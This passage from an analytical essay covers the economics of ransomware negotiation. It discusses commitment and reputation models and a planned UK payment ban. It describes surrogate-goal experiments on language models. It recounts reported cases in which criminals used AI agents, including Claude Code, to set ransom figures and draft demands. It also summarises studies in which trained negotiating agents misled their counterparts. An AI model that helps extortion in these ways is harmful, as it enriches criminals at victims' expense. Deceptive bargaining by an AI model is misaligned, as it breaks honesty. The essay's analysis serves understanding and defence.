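The firm does better by locking in unless it thinks the extorter is more than five-sevenths (about 71%) likely to have locked in, and the same is true for the extorter. In one equilibrium, each side locks in with exactly that probability. About half of all negotiations then end in impasse, and each side gains about $69,000 on average, half of what it would get if both stayed flexible. There are also equilibria in which only one side locks in, but strangers have no obvious way to agree on which side that should be. Easy and reliable commitment could therefore leave both sides worse off.

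A delegate's threat can work even if the other side is not certain that the delegate will stick to it. Abreu and Gul, in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), assume that each side has a small probability of being a bargainer that never changes its demand. Ordinary bargainers then have a reason to imitate this type, and each side waits for the other to concede. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems that it will never change its demand.

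In the example, suppose the extorter insists on $230,000 and the firm on $90,000, with delay costing each side 10% a week. If each side has a 1% chance of being immovable, an ordinary bargainer on either side expects to gain only $70,000, the same as if it had conceded at the start. Together these gains make up half of the $280,000, and delay destroys the rest. If the extorter's chance of being immovable rises to 5% while the firm's stays at 1%, Abreu and Gul's equations imply that the firm gives in at once about 80% of the time and that an ordinary extorter's expected gain rises to $182,000. An ordinary firm still expects $70,000, because the extorter's extra gain comes from avoiding delay.

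This is probably the best argument that a model could supply commitment. An extorter who would never believe a person's final offer might think there is a 5% chance that software cannot go higher. But the advantage comes from having a stronger reputation for firmness than the other side, and it disappears if both sides use similar delegates. Abreu and Gul also show that when both sides are very unlikely to be immovable and can imitate many different demands, the split depends on their relative patience, much as in Rubinstein's theory.

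### People against committed programs

Researchers have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to test how people respond to programs that cannot change their strategy. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can force an unequal relationship between the scores by following a fixed rule. For every point the opponent earns above the mutual defection payoff, the player using the rule might earn three above it. The opponent still does best by cooperating every time, even though this helps the other player more.

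In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had people play 60 rounds of the game against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, but they earned less than the generous programs, which let their partners do at least as well as themselves. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs even though refusing lowered their own earnings. It lowered the programs' earnings by more.

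Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), when people played for several hundred rounds and knew their opponent was a computer. Once people had learned how the programs behaved, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate ones as with the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

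Refusing to cooperate can be worthwhile if it might persuade the opponent to behave better. Against a fixed program, refusing only loses points, but people need time to discover this. Knowing that the opponent was a computer probably helped them discover it, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole difference.

A ransom victim normally negotiates once and has little time to learn, so the 2014 result is the better guide to how a first-time victim would behave. A professional negotiator who meets the same group's delegate in many cases is more like the people in the longer experiment, and might advise clients to stop resisting a program that never changes. If so, an extorter would gain by revealing that it uses a program. The comparison is loose, because nobody in these games had committed a crime against the other player, and refusing to pay a real extorter can also protect future victims.

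### Victims who cannot pay

A firm can announce that it never pays ransoms, but the people who adopted the policy can usually reverse it, and an extorter may expect them to do so after a week of closed factories. A law is harder to reverse. If the firm cannot legally pay and would obey the law, there is no bargaining range, and the extorter's only option is the $20,000 sale.

The UK government plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure such as power stations. It announced the plan on 3 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The government intends to include the ban in the forthcoming National Security Bill.

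Organisations outside the banned sectors could still pay unless sanctions forbade it. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The announcement did not mention an earlier proposal that would have required victims outside those sectors to notify officials before paying. They would now report a payment only after making it.

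The government says it will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but will not publish a full list, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Schelling's requirement that the other side see a commitment applies here. Anyone can recognise a school or a hospital, but it may be much less obvious whether the ban covers a private logistics company.

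Suppose an attack costs $40,000 to carry out, a quarter of the victims who are allowed to pay settle for $160,000, and the extorter sells the files of each victim who doesn't pay for $20,000. An attack then brings in an average of $55,000 from a victim who is allowed to pay and $20,000 from one who is banned from paying. An extorter that can tell them apart will leave the banned victims alone. But if it can't, and 40% of potential victims are banned from paying, an average attack still brings in $41,000, so the extorter will attack them all. The ban would then prevent some payments without protecting the banned firms from attack.

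Experts Martin mentions have also doubted that a targeted ban would change whom criminals attack, because many attacks are opportunistic. Language models might weaken that objection by making it easier to check who a victim is before putting effort into an attack. The stolen files might include the government's letter telling the firm that the ban applies to it. That would come too late to prevent the break-in, but the extorter would know there was little point in negotiating.

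A visible ban may also push attacks towards firms that can still pay. Its credibility will depend on what the government does when a hospital says that patients will die without its records. If ministers make one exception, later extorters will have reason to hope for another.

### Delegates that absorb threats

Commitment can also remove the damage when talks fail, without changing either side's bargaining position. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* illustrates this with two countries that want the same desert. Each can demand it or give way, with or without an army. Having an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both raise one, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament delegates the decision to a commission it trusts more than itself.

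The parliaments could jointly order their commissions to go without armies and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Because the commissions would face a choice with the same structure as before, they should demand or give way exactly as they would have with armies. But if both demanded the desert, nobody would die. Oesterheld and Conitzer define a safe Pareto improvement as a change of instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as before, without anyone having to predict how the delegates will play.

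The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could secretly keep its army.

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats against one party. In Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues' example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could make his AI agent as averse to the rival burning $100 of its own money as it is to the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

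The researchers tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The models had to decide whether to give in. The aim was for each model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one.

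They compared four methods:

- A prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses.
- Three separate requests, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then answered the translation without seeing the original.
- The same three requests, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

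Fine-tuning and the three-request methods matched the original responses much more closely than the simple prompt did. The three-request approach also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The results for GPT-3.5 are less complete because it refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable answers.

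These tests used old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones might follow even a simple prompt more accurately. The threatener's behavior is more uncertain, because the tests measured how a model responded to written threats, with no opponent choosing which threat to make. In this version of the method, a rival is indifferent between burning money and running the advertisements, so it might still choose the harmful option. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but the rival would have to know and believe this.

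The method is harder to use when the threat is to publish stolen files. Publishing them takes the extorter little money or effort, so the harmless substitute would have to take as little, and the firm would have to pay just as readily to prevent it. The firm would also have to accept the substitute threat only from someone who held its files, or people without them could make the same threat. An extorter that wants to frighten its next victim may also prefer to do visible damage to this one.

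Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a kind of safe Pareto improvement that does not require changing what the delegates want. The players first commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result of a symbolic game. They then play that game, for instance by writing down moves and revealing them together. In one example, each side loses 2 units in a clash instead of 9, while the other outcomes leave neither side worse off and keep the same strategic structure.

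Agreements to make side payments would not fix the locking problem in the ransom example. Three of its four outcomes already divide the whole $280,000, so an agreement that hurts neither side must leave those payoffs unchanged. To keep the game's structure, the new payoffs must also be a linear rescaling of the old ones, and a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the impasse would be as bad as before.

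Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement is possible in almost any game where the players' total gain can vary, if an outside party buys a contract whose value depends on the symbolic result. In theory that would include the ransom example, but somebody would have to enforce a contract between a company, an anonymous criminal and an investor. Such an arrangement is much more likely to work between two companies in a lawsuit or two governments in a dispute.

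## What each side can learn about the other's limit

The firm in the example would pay up to $300,000, but it has an incentive to claim that its limit is $100,000. A firm whose limit really was $100,000 would make the same claim. An extorter that cannot tell the two firms apart has to choose between a demand that the poorer one will refuse and a demand well below what the richer one would pay. Rubinstein's formula leaves this problem out because its players know each other's limits.

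### Why secret limits cause both discounts and impasses

Extorters usually start by guessing the victim's limit. GuidePoint Security reports that ransomware groups commonly set their demands using business databases such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. Suppose that firms with the same revenue as the one in the example have limits spread evenly between $0 and $400,000, and that the extorter makes a single final demand, *p*. A firm accepts with probability (400,000 − *p*) / 400,000, and a payment is worth *p* − 20,000 more to the extorter than selling the files. The extorter's expected gain is the product of the two, which is highest when *p* is $210,000.

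The firm in the example pays the $210,000 and keeps $90,000 that it would have given up if the extorter had known its limit. A firm with a limit of $200,000 refuses, and the extorter sells its files for $20,000, although both sides would have preferred any price between those two amounts. Of all firms with this revenue, 47.5% pay, 47.5% end in this kind of impasse because the extorter doesn't know their limits, and the remaining 5% have limits below what the files fetch elsewhere.

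If the extorter knew every firm's limit, it would demand just under that limit each time, and 95% of firms would pay. Its average gain over resale would double, from about $90,000 per firm to about $180,000. Half of the increase would come from charging more to firms that would have paid $210,000 anyway, and half from firms that would have refused it. The change would not show up in the average ransom, which would still be about $210,000 because the new payers have low limits.

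A rough estimate of the other side's limit is less useful than the exact figure, and a wrong estimate can be worse than guessing. The table shows the extorter's best single demand under different beliefs about a firm whose true limit is $300,000.

| What the extorter believes about the limit | Best demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from $0 to $400,000 | $210,000 | Firm pays |
| Between $250,000 and $350,000 | $250,000 | Firm pays |
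| Exactly $300,000 | Just under $300,000 | Firm pays |
| Between $450,000 and $550,000 | $450,000 | Firm refuses |

An extorter who reads the firm's accounts could easily make the mistake in the last row. Accounts show what a firm can afford, but its limit depends on how much harm it expects from publication. A firm with $5 million in the bank might pay nothing to suppress a set of dull invoices. Stolen files reveal the limit only if they include something like a board paper on ransom policy. Attackers might also learn it by reading the firm's email during the talks, if they still have access, or from the firm's negotiator. TechSpot's *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers* reports that at least one professional negotiator secretly worked with the attackers.

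Real extorters can lower a demand that fails, which rescues some deals. But the firm doesn't know the extorter's minimum either, which creates a second reason to hold back. In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple case in which each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the payer's price is at least as high as the demander's, they settle halfway between the two. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400,000. In the best-known equilibrium, a firm with a limit of $300,000 writes about $233,000, an extorter with a minimum of $20,000 writes about $113,000, and the ransom is about $173,000. Because the firm understates its limit and the extorter overstates its minimum, they reach a deal only if the limit is at least $100,000 above the minimum. A firm with a limit of $110,000 gets no deal with this extorter, even though both would accept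 any ransom between $20,000 and $110,000.

A better procedure would not solve the problem completely. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite about bargaining in which both sides have private limits. It shows that, in general, no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides if participation is voluntary and neither side has a reason to lie. A model that helped one side estimate the other's limit would therefore address a real cause of failed negotiations, which in extortion would be bad for victims as a group.

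### What models did in the recorded cases

In the operation that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. The targets included healthcare providers, a defence contractor and a financial institution. After the theft, Claude picked out exact financial figures and staff numbers for the demands, which gave victims 48 to 72 hours and referred to their industry's regulations. Anthropic published simulated versions of the demands and of Claude's plans for profiting from the thefts. One simulated plan covers an organisation's budget, cash and salaries, and includes an estimated chance that extortion would succeed. A simulated demand presents the price as a fraction of what publication would cost the victim. That cost is closer to the victim's reservation price than its bank balance is.

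The evidence that a model did this work is strong, because the criminal used Anthropic's own service, and the company investigated the accounts and then banned them. The evidence that the model chose good ransom amounts is much weaker. Anthropic says Claude calculated "optimal" amounts, but without any reported payments, we can't tell whether they were optimal.

FulcrumSec seems to have used a model to show a victim how bad its position was. In the negotiation that GuidePoint Security described in July 2026, the group explained, step by step, how a single identifier connected each customer's name to bank details, identity documents and other records held in separate tables. As evidence of a model, GuidePoint cites the speed and quality of the analysis and the group's messages, which were clearer than those of most groups whose members are not native English speakers. The inference is reasonable,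 but a capable database engineer who writes good English would produce similar work. GuidePoint judged that the analysis gave FulcrumSec a firm position and little reason to move from it. GuidePoint did not report whether the victim paid.

FulcrumSec makes larger claims. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that the group told a journalism site it had stolen 1.3 terabytes of data from the drug company Novo Nordisk. It said that a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private research models, and that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years of work. Its opening demand was $25 million. If a competitor would buy the data, the lowest ransom FulcrumSec would accept would be very high. But a drug company that built a product on stolen research would risk lawsuits and prosecution, so the group may be largely exaggerating the resale value.

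DragonForce made a different kind of claim, that it had lawyers, which it also advertised to criminals who might use its software in attacks. GuidePoint Security, which suspects that the "lawyer" is a model, calls the claim "almost certainly false". It does not say what any victim paid after hearing about the lawyers. Uren notes that both FulcrumSec and DragonForce have verifiable records of extortion and have sometimes received money, but neither record links a payment to the use of a model.

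The Israeli case of November 2026 shows most clearly how a model responds to an offer. The hackers had about half a million of the company's files, from which the AI agent derived its $500,000 figure. According to Israel National News, a company representative replied that his manager would not approve anything near that amount, that experts put the typical cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000, and that the company was willing to negotiate. The hackers passed this reply to the agent. It concluded that the company was open to negotiation and advised them to present the payment as insurance against greater damage.

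The representative had just said the company was open to negotiation, so working that out took little skill. The range he mentioned was more revealing, because a company that brings up $80,000 can probably pay it. In the published accounts, the agent did not use that range to recommend a new price.

A low first offer is an ordinary response to a high first demand and reveals little about the limit of the company making it, so the gap between $500,000 and $80,000 does not show that the agent set the demand badly. Group-IB, a security company, describes a similar gap in a complaint that a ransomware attacker posted on a criminal forum in July 2025. The attacker had demanded $500,000, and a recovery firm had offered $60,000. There is no indication that a model chose that demand.

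The account of the Israeli case comes from Gambit Security, which investigated the attack and described it to Israel's Channel 12. According to NEWSru.co.il, the attack took place a few weeks before the broadcast, and Gambit considers it one of the first cases it has found of a model helping to conduct ransom talks. It isn't known whether the victim paid. The accounts don't explain how Gambit saw the agent's advice. In a separate investigation, Gambit found a server that a gang called Aur0ra had left open to the internet, and read 28 chat sessions between the gang's hackers and an AI agent, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. Similar logs would explain the detail in the Israeli case.

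A group called TITAN makes the boldest claims, which researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies described to the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in October 2026, in *ИИ-вымогатели* (2026). TITAN says it has built an AI module that sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds those that would most damage the victim's reputation and looks for signs of tax evasion. The module then supposedly calculates the largest sum the victim is certain to be able to pay. TITAN also says it runs the module on its own equipment and can process up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour.

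No investigator has reported testing the module or seeing a ransom that it set. TITAN has reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes that the extorter already knows its limit may not bother to haggle. Positive Technologies also has an interest, since its analyst recommended the company's own data-protection software in the same article. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* also describes leaked chats in which members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed using their own models to search stolen data for valuable files. Those chats were not advertising, so they are better evidence of what criminals want, but they show a plan rather than a working system.

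Security companies' enthusiasm is a more general problem. In *Beyond the Hype*, written for the British defence research institute RUSI, Lyne and MacColl argue that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime and are sceptical of marketers who describe a revolution. Uren describes cases that give this view some support. Two hackers used models to break into many organisations, including nine Mexican government agencies in one hacker's case, but both struggled to make money from their access. A program that used a model to run an entire ransomware attack directed victims' payments to an example address copied from Bitcoin's documentation. It also did not keep the decryption keys, so paying could not have recovered any data.

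### Proof, bluff and what a victim can check

FulcrumSec's analysis and DragonForce's lawyers could both raise the price, but only the analysis describes harm that the extorter can certainly cause. Suppose the firm in the example thinks nobody could connect its customer records, and would pay only $100,000 to keep them private. The extorter then proves that they can be connected, and the firm's limit rises to $300,000. If the two sides split the range evenly, the ransom rises from $60,000 to $160,000. The extorter has changed the firm's limit without discovering it, by correcting the firm's mistake about its own data.

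An extorter that can prove it has a firm's data has good reason to do so, and the firm can reasonably become suspicious of one that refuses. But a genuine sample shows only that the extorter has that sample, and perhaps the table it came from, not that the extorter has all the data it lists.

The firm is well placed to check such claims because it has the original database and the people who built it. Its own model could compare the extorter's samples with the firm's records, check whether the samples are current, and try to reproduce the claimed connection between tables. It could also count the affected customers and search the system's logs for signs of how much data left the network. The firm would want to run that model on a system the attackers cannot read. If the logs are missing, no model can establish what the extorter did not take.

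Companies could do much of this work before an attack. According to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Positive Technologies advises companies to sort their information by importance in advance. Positive Technologies sells software for this purpose, but the advice is sensible because a company that already knows which of its files would do the most harm does not have to learn it from an extorter.

The firm should check a bluff such as DragonForce's differently, by testing whether the legal argument is correct. Whether the lawyers exist hardly matters, because the same argument should worry the firm equally whether it comes from a language model or a barrister. If the extorter says that publication would bring a fine, the firm's model could look up the rule, check whether it applies to a company of that size and industry, and work out whether the theft alone would bring the fine. If so, the fine should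 not affect the firm's limit.

The firm's model might give wrong answers as fluently as the extorter's does, so a lawyer should check any legal conclusion that would change the limit significantly. GuidePoint Security also recommends expert counsel and trained negotiators, who can tell a group's routine bluffs from credible threats. A model would mostly help them work faster. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate it would be in the first days of an attack, when the firm has to decide how to reply.

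### What the firm can learn about the extorter

An extorter that has stolen a firm's accounts knows a good deal about the firm's finances. The firm usually has no comparable files on the extorter, so it has to use the extorter's past behaviour to estimate the lowest payment it would accept. If the firm knew that the extorter would accept anything above $20,000, it could offer $25,000 and wait.

Leaks sometimes help a victim estimate an attacker's limit. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found screenshots of a negotiation in which The Gentlemen opened at $250,000 and received $190,000, a discount of 24%. A firm facing the same group would learn that the group's opening price is negotiable, but not its minimum, which could have been anywhere up to $190,000. Someone with records of a hundred such negotiations could make a better estimate by looking for the lowest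 prices the group has accepted from victims of a similar size. Insurers and professional negotiators are the most likely to have those records. A model could search them quickly, but a firm using a public chatbot on its own would not have access to them.

The extorter's claims about resale are also worth checking. If the extorter says that a competitor has offered $150,000 for the files, it is claiming that it won't accept less than that, and the price under an even split would rise from $160,000 to $225,000. The firm's model could compare the claim with known prices for similar data to check for a bluff, which the extorter also expects when the firm says it can't pay more than $100,000.

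### Models that know what the other side wants

The recorded cases do not settle whether a model can use information to get a better price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of the same model bargaining over a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had private priorities. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each result from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

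When only one side received the summary, that side gained little or nothing from it. When only the seller received it, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss is less certain because it is under two standard errors. When only the buyer received it, the buyer's score rose by just 0.016, about the size of the sampling error.

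The agents understood what they had read. The main model in the study, Qwen3-235B, writes out its reasoning before making an offer, so Cosentino and colleagues could see what each agent believed. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were correct. But when agents conceded something the other side wanted, they rarely got anything important in return, and the informed side tended to get the least. Sellers generally used their knowledge to please the buyer. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

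The researchers then required each agent to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

This experiment gave agents the other side's priorities but not its limit. The study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is closer to the ransom example, because it revealed limits in some conditions. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap groceries such as rice and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. There were always prices that both could accept. Depending on the condition, both agents knew each other's limits, only one did, or neither did. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew only the interval it came from. Five models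 each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves.

With every model, an agent that alone knew both limits got less than half of the available gains, although standard theory predicts that it will take most of them. The seller got between 28% and 42% when only it knew both limits, depending on the model, and the buyer got between 32% and 37% when only it knew. When both sides had full information, they split the gains almost evenly. Almost all the negotiations ended in a deal, so the informed agents did not lose out by holding firm too long.

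The informed agents did mislead, according to GPT-5.2, which rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 1 for statements that are misleading but technically true. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were mildly trusting, at 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity, and still came out ahead. These ratings come from a single model that was also one of those tested, but the prices do not depend on them.

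Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to the uninformed side opening with a more extreme price, towards which the informed side then concedes. Something similar could happen to an extorter's delegate. An informed delegate might open at the firm's limit of $300,000, whereas an uninformed one might open at $500,000. If the firm opened at $10,000 and the two sides met halfway, the informed delegate would get $155,000 and the uninformed one $255,000. A person who knew the limit could still open at $500,000 and use the knowledge only to decide when to stop conceding.

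Training can remove the weakness. The researchers further trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own earnings. After training, informed buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the available gains, and informed sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. In the 47% case, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing. The trained agents' honesty ratings also fell, but in one example from the researchers, the model kept nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training while making much more aggressive price offers. The improvement seems to come more from holding out for better prices than from lying more effectively.

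### Why the cases look stronger than the experiments

The recorded cases and the experiments conflict less than they first seem to. The cases show models finding information, explaining it and recommending a price. None shows what the same criminal would have received without a model, and none includes a confirmed payment for a ransom that a model set. Investigators naturally notice when a demand is sophisticated, whereas the experiments by Cosentino and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured what agents obtained.

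The models also did different work in the experiments than in the hacking cases. The researchers gave the agent the other side's priorities or limit, whereas FulcrumSec and the hackers in the Israeli case had to find what mattered in a large mass of stolen material. That search would take a person a long time, and it is probably where a model saves an extorter the most effort. The experiments also had no equivalent of FulcrumSec's proof, because nothing an agent wrote could increase what the other side stood to lose.

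It also matters whether the model or a person makes the offers. In the experiments, the models bargained as delegates and failed mainly at turning what they knew into firm offers. In the Israeli case, the model gave advice and people decided how to use it. An experienced extorter might use the model's estimate of the firm's finances but ignore its suggestions about how to bargain. A person could also trust the estimate too much, treating $500,000 as a fact because the model had read so many files to produce it.

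The laboratory evidence is also mixed. Cosentino and colleagues note that in Deng and colleagues' earlier experiments, models exploited private information when they bargained over price alone. Both 2026 studies mostly set copies of a model against each other, so both bargainers were often agreeable. Neither side had anything real to lose. A frightened manager might concede more than a copy of the extorter's model would, or might stop replying.

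For now, an extorter is more likely to benefit from using a model to read the stolen files than from using one to bargain with what they reveal. The training results suggest that this could change quickly, since a small model learned to use the other side's limit once it had an incentive to. Likewise, if the firm discovers that the extorter will accept $20,000, it may do better to give that figure to a human negotiator than to an ordinary model.

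## Pressure and rapport in crisis negotiation

An extorter who cannot find out the firm's limit may still be able to push the firm past it. A manager who expects to lose her job if the files come out might agree to $350,000, even though the board set a limit of $300,000 when everyone was calmer. Police negotiators have long experience of how fear and anger affect judgement. Both they and extorters rely on these effects, though the police usually try to calm the other person and extorters try to alarm the victim.

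### What police negotiators do

Negotiators distinguish instrumental demands, such as money or a getaway car, from expressive ones, where the person mainly wants to be heard or taken seriously. The same demand can be either. A man barricaded in his flat who insists on seeing his ex-wife may want a particular promise from her, or he may want somebody to understand how bad his year has been. Trading concessions might resolve the situation if he wants the promise, but it would probably achieve nothing if he wants to be understood.

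Most cases that police negotiators handle are mainly expressive. *Effective Police Negotiation* (Grubb, 2023) cites Scottish records from 2005 to 2008 in which 59% of the incidents negotiators attended involved a threat of deliberate self-harm. It also cites an American estimate that 90% of critical incidents are emotional crises with no hostage.

The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed the best-known guide to such conversations, the Behavioral Change Stairway Model. It has five steps:

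1. Active listening. The negotiator asks open questions, paraphrases the answers, names the emotions she hears and leaves silences for the person to fill.
2. Empathy. By listening, she shows that she understands how things look to the person, which does not require her to agree.
3. Rapport. The person begins to trust her and to talk more freely.
4. Influence. She starts to suggest what the person might do next.
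5. Behavioural change. The person acts on a suggestion, for instance by coming out.

The order matters because people in distress reason badly. In experiments that Grubb reviews, anxious people looked through their options haphazardly, sometimes chose one without considering the others, and paid less attention to persuasive arguments. A good argument may therefore fail to persuade someone in the first minute who would accept it two hours later. This may also be why an extorter might want a quick answer from a frightened manager.

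Paul Taylor, a psychologist at Lancaster University, used coded transcripts to build a model of crisis communication that does not assume conversations follow a fixed order. At any moment a speaker may be avoiding the conversation, competing or cooperating. In each state, the speaker may care most about practical matters, the relationship, or identity (how they appear to themselves and others). What they say also varies in intensity. Taylor arranged these three dimensions as a cylinder. Under this model, a negotiator who answers "you think I'm a coward" with an offer of food has replied to a remark about identity with a practical proposal, and is likely to make things worse.

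Ellen Giebels, a psychologist at the University of Twente, sorted the ways of influencing someone in a crisis into ten classes. Three concern the speaker: being kind, stressing what the two sides have in common, and appearing credible. The other seven concern the content of the message: emotional appeals, intimidation, restrictions such as deadlines, direct pressure, appeals to rules, exchange, and rational argument. Extorters use many of the same methods. A countdown is a restriction, a discount for quick payment is an exchange, and DragonForce's invented lawyers are an appeal to rules.

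Grubb also recommends techniques from research on sales and persuasion, such as making a large request that the other person will probably refuse, then a smaller one. Many experiments outside policing have found that this makes people more likely to agree to the smaller request. A ransom demand that falls from $500,000 to $250,000 follows the same pattern, so the firm should compare the second figure with its limit and ignore the first.

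### How good the evidence is

Grubb acknowledges that nobody has yet validated an empirically derived model of effective crisis negotiation. The stairway rests mostly on practitioners' experience and on research into psychotherapy. A review of 24 therapy studies found a correlation of 0.26 between the quality of the client's relationship with the therapist and how well treatment worked, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Therapy also differs from crisis negotiation in that the client has usually chosen to be there and the therapist may have months to work with them.

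Research on training has similar limits. *Talk Them and Walk Them* (2026) draws on interviews with eight Australian police officers about a three-day de-escalation course, which three of them taught. Such interviews can show whether officers find a course useful, but not whether it changes how incidents end. In *Development and Validation of a Role-Play Test* (2005), Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues used simulations to see whether a test could distinguish expert negotiators from non-experts. Even a test that does this well may only measure how closely people follow their training.

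Transcripts of real incidents are better evidence, though researchers have few of them. Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic style matching and negotiation outcome*, studied nine hostage negotiations. They divided each into six stages and measured how similarly the police negotiator and the hostage taker used words in 18 linguistic categories. The successful negotiations had more matching overall, because matching in the unsuccessful ones rose and fell sharply between stages.

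With nine cases, one or two unusual incidents could have produced much of this result. Cause and effect are also unclear, because a hostage taker who is already considering surrender may find it easier to talk like the negotiator. Ireland and Henderson found in 2014 that matching can also go with less cooperation, perhaps because people who are arguing copy each other too.

Language models can easily imitate a person's style. Copying the other side's phrasing gives a model an advantage if style matching helps to create trust, but not if matching is only a by-product of trust. Swaab and colleagues (2011) proposed that mimicry in text negotiations helps most near the start, when people decide whether to trust each other. Their claim is causal, but it concerns ordinary negotiations, in which neither side has threatened the other.

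*Interaction patterns in crisis negotiations* (Giebels and Taylor, 2009) compared perpetrators from low-context cultures, where people tend to state their meaning explicitly, with those from high-context cultures, where they leave more unsaid. The low-context perpetrators used persuasive arguments more often and were more willing to compromise in response to them. They also made more threats, particularly in the first half of the talks, but the high-context perpetrators were more likely to answer a threat with another threat. These findings are hard to apply to ransomware because victims often have little idea where the extorter comes from.

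### Language models as listeners

People often like the way language models express sympathy. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* describes four experiments in which participants judged ChatGPT's replies more compassionate than those written by people, including trained crisis responders. But the participants rated only written replies, whereas a crisis negotiator has to keep a conversation going with someone who may be angry or silent.

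Models do less well in longer exchanges. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2 talk to simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The models calmed the person about equally well, but all four wrote too much and talked more than they listened. They also offered solutions before exploring the situation, which meant they started at the fourth step of the stairway.

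GPT-4.1 also played all the people in crisis, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged the conversations, so real people might have reacted differently. The models are also about a year old. However, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict and peace negotiations, noticed a similar fault when it asked six leading models for advice on resolving conflicts. According to IFIT, all six fell short of minimum professional standards and gave advice without first asking the basic questions a human mediator would ask.

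The fault seems fixable, since a developer could train or instruct a model to ask more questions and write less. It would also matter less if the model only advised a person. In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied AI tools for humanitarian negotiators, who bargain for access to people in need. They concluded that the tools should support what negotiators already do, such as weighing possible compromises and checking information with colleagues.

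Police are more likely to meet language models in training than in a real siege. In *Adaptive De-escalation Trainer*, Sridhar, Lopez and colleagues (2025) piloted a simulator in which a model plays a person in crisis and a synthetic voice changes tone in response to keywords the officer uses. The simulator could give officers far more practice than human role-players can, but they might learn which words calm the simulator, and those may not calm people. *DeEscalWild* (2026) is a benchmark for testing whether small models can provide this kind of training. Nobody seems to have published a test of a model negotiating in a real hostage or barricade incident.

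### What ransom chats contain

In extortion, the extorter is usually calmer than the distressed person receiving the threat. The demand for money is instrumental, and listening to the extorter will not remove it. The firm may therefore get more from crisis techniques by using them with its own staff. Before anyone replies, a colleague could slow down the manager who received the threat and let her say what she is afraid of before discussing options. A model that answers her first message with a long plan would be poorly suited to this role.

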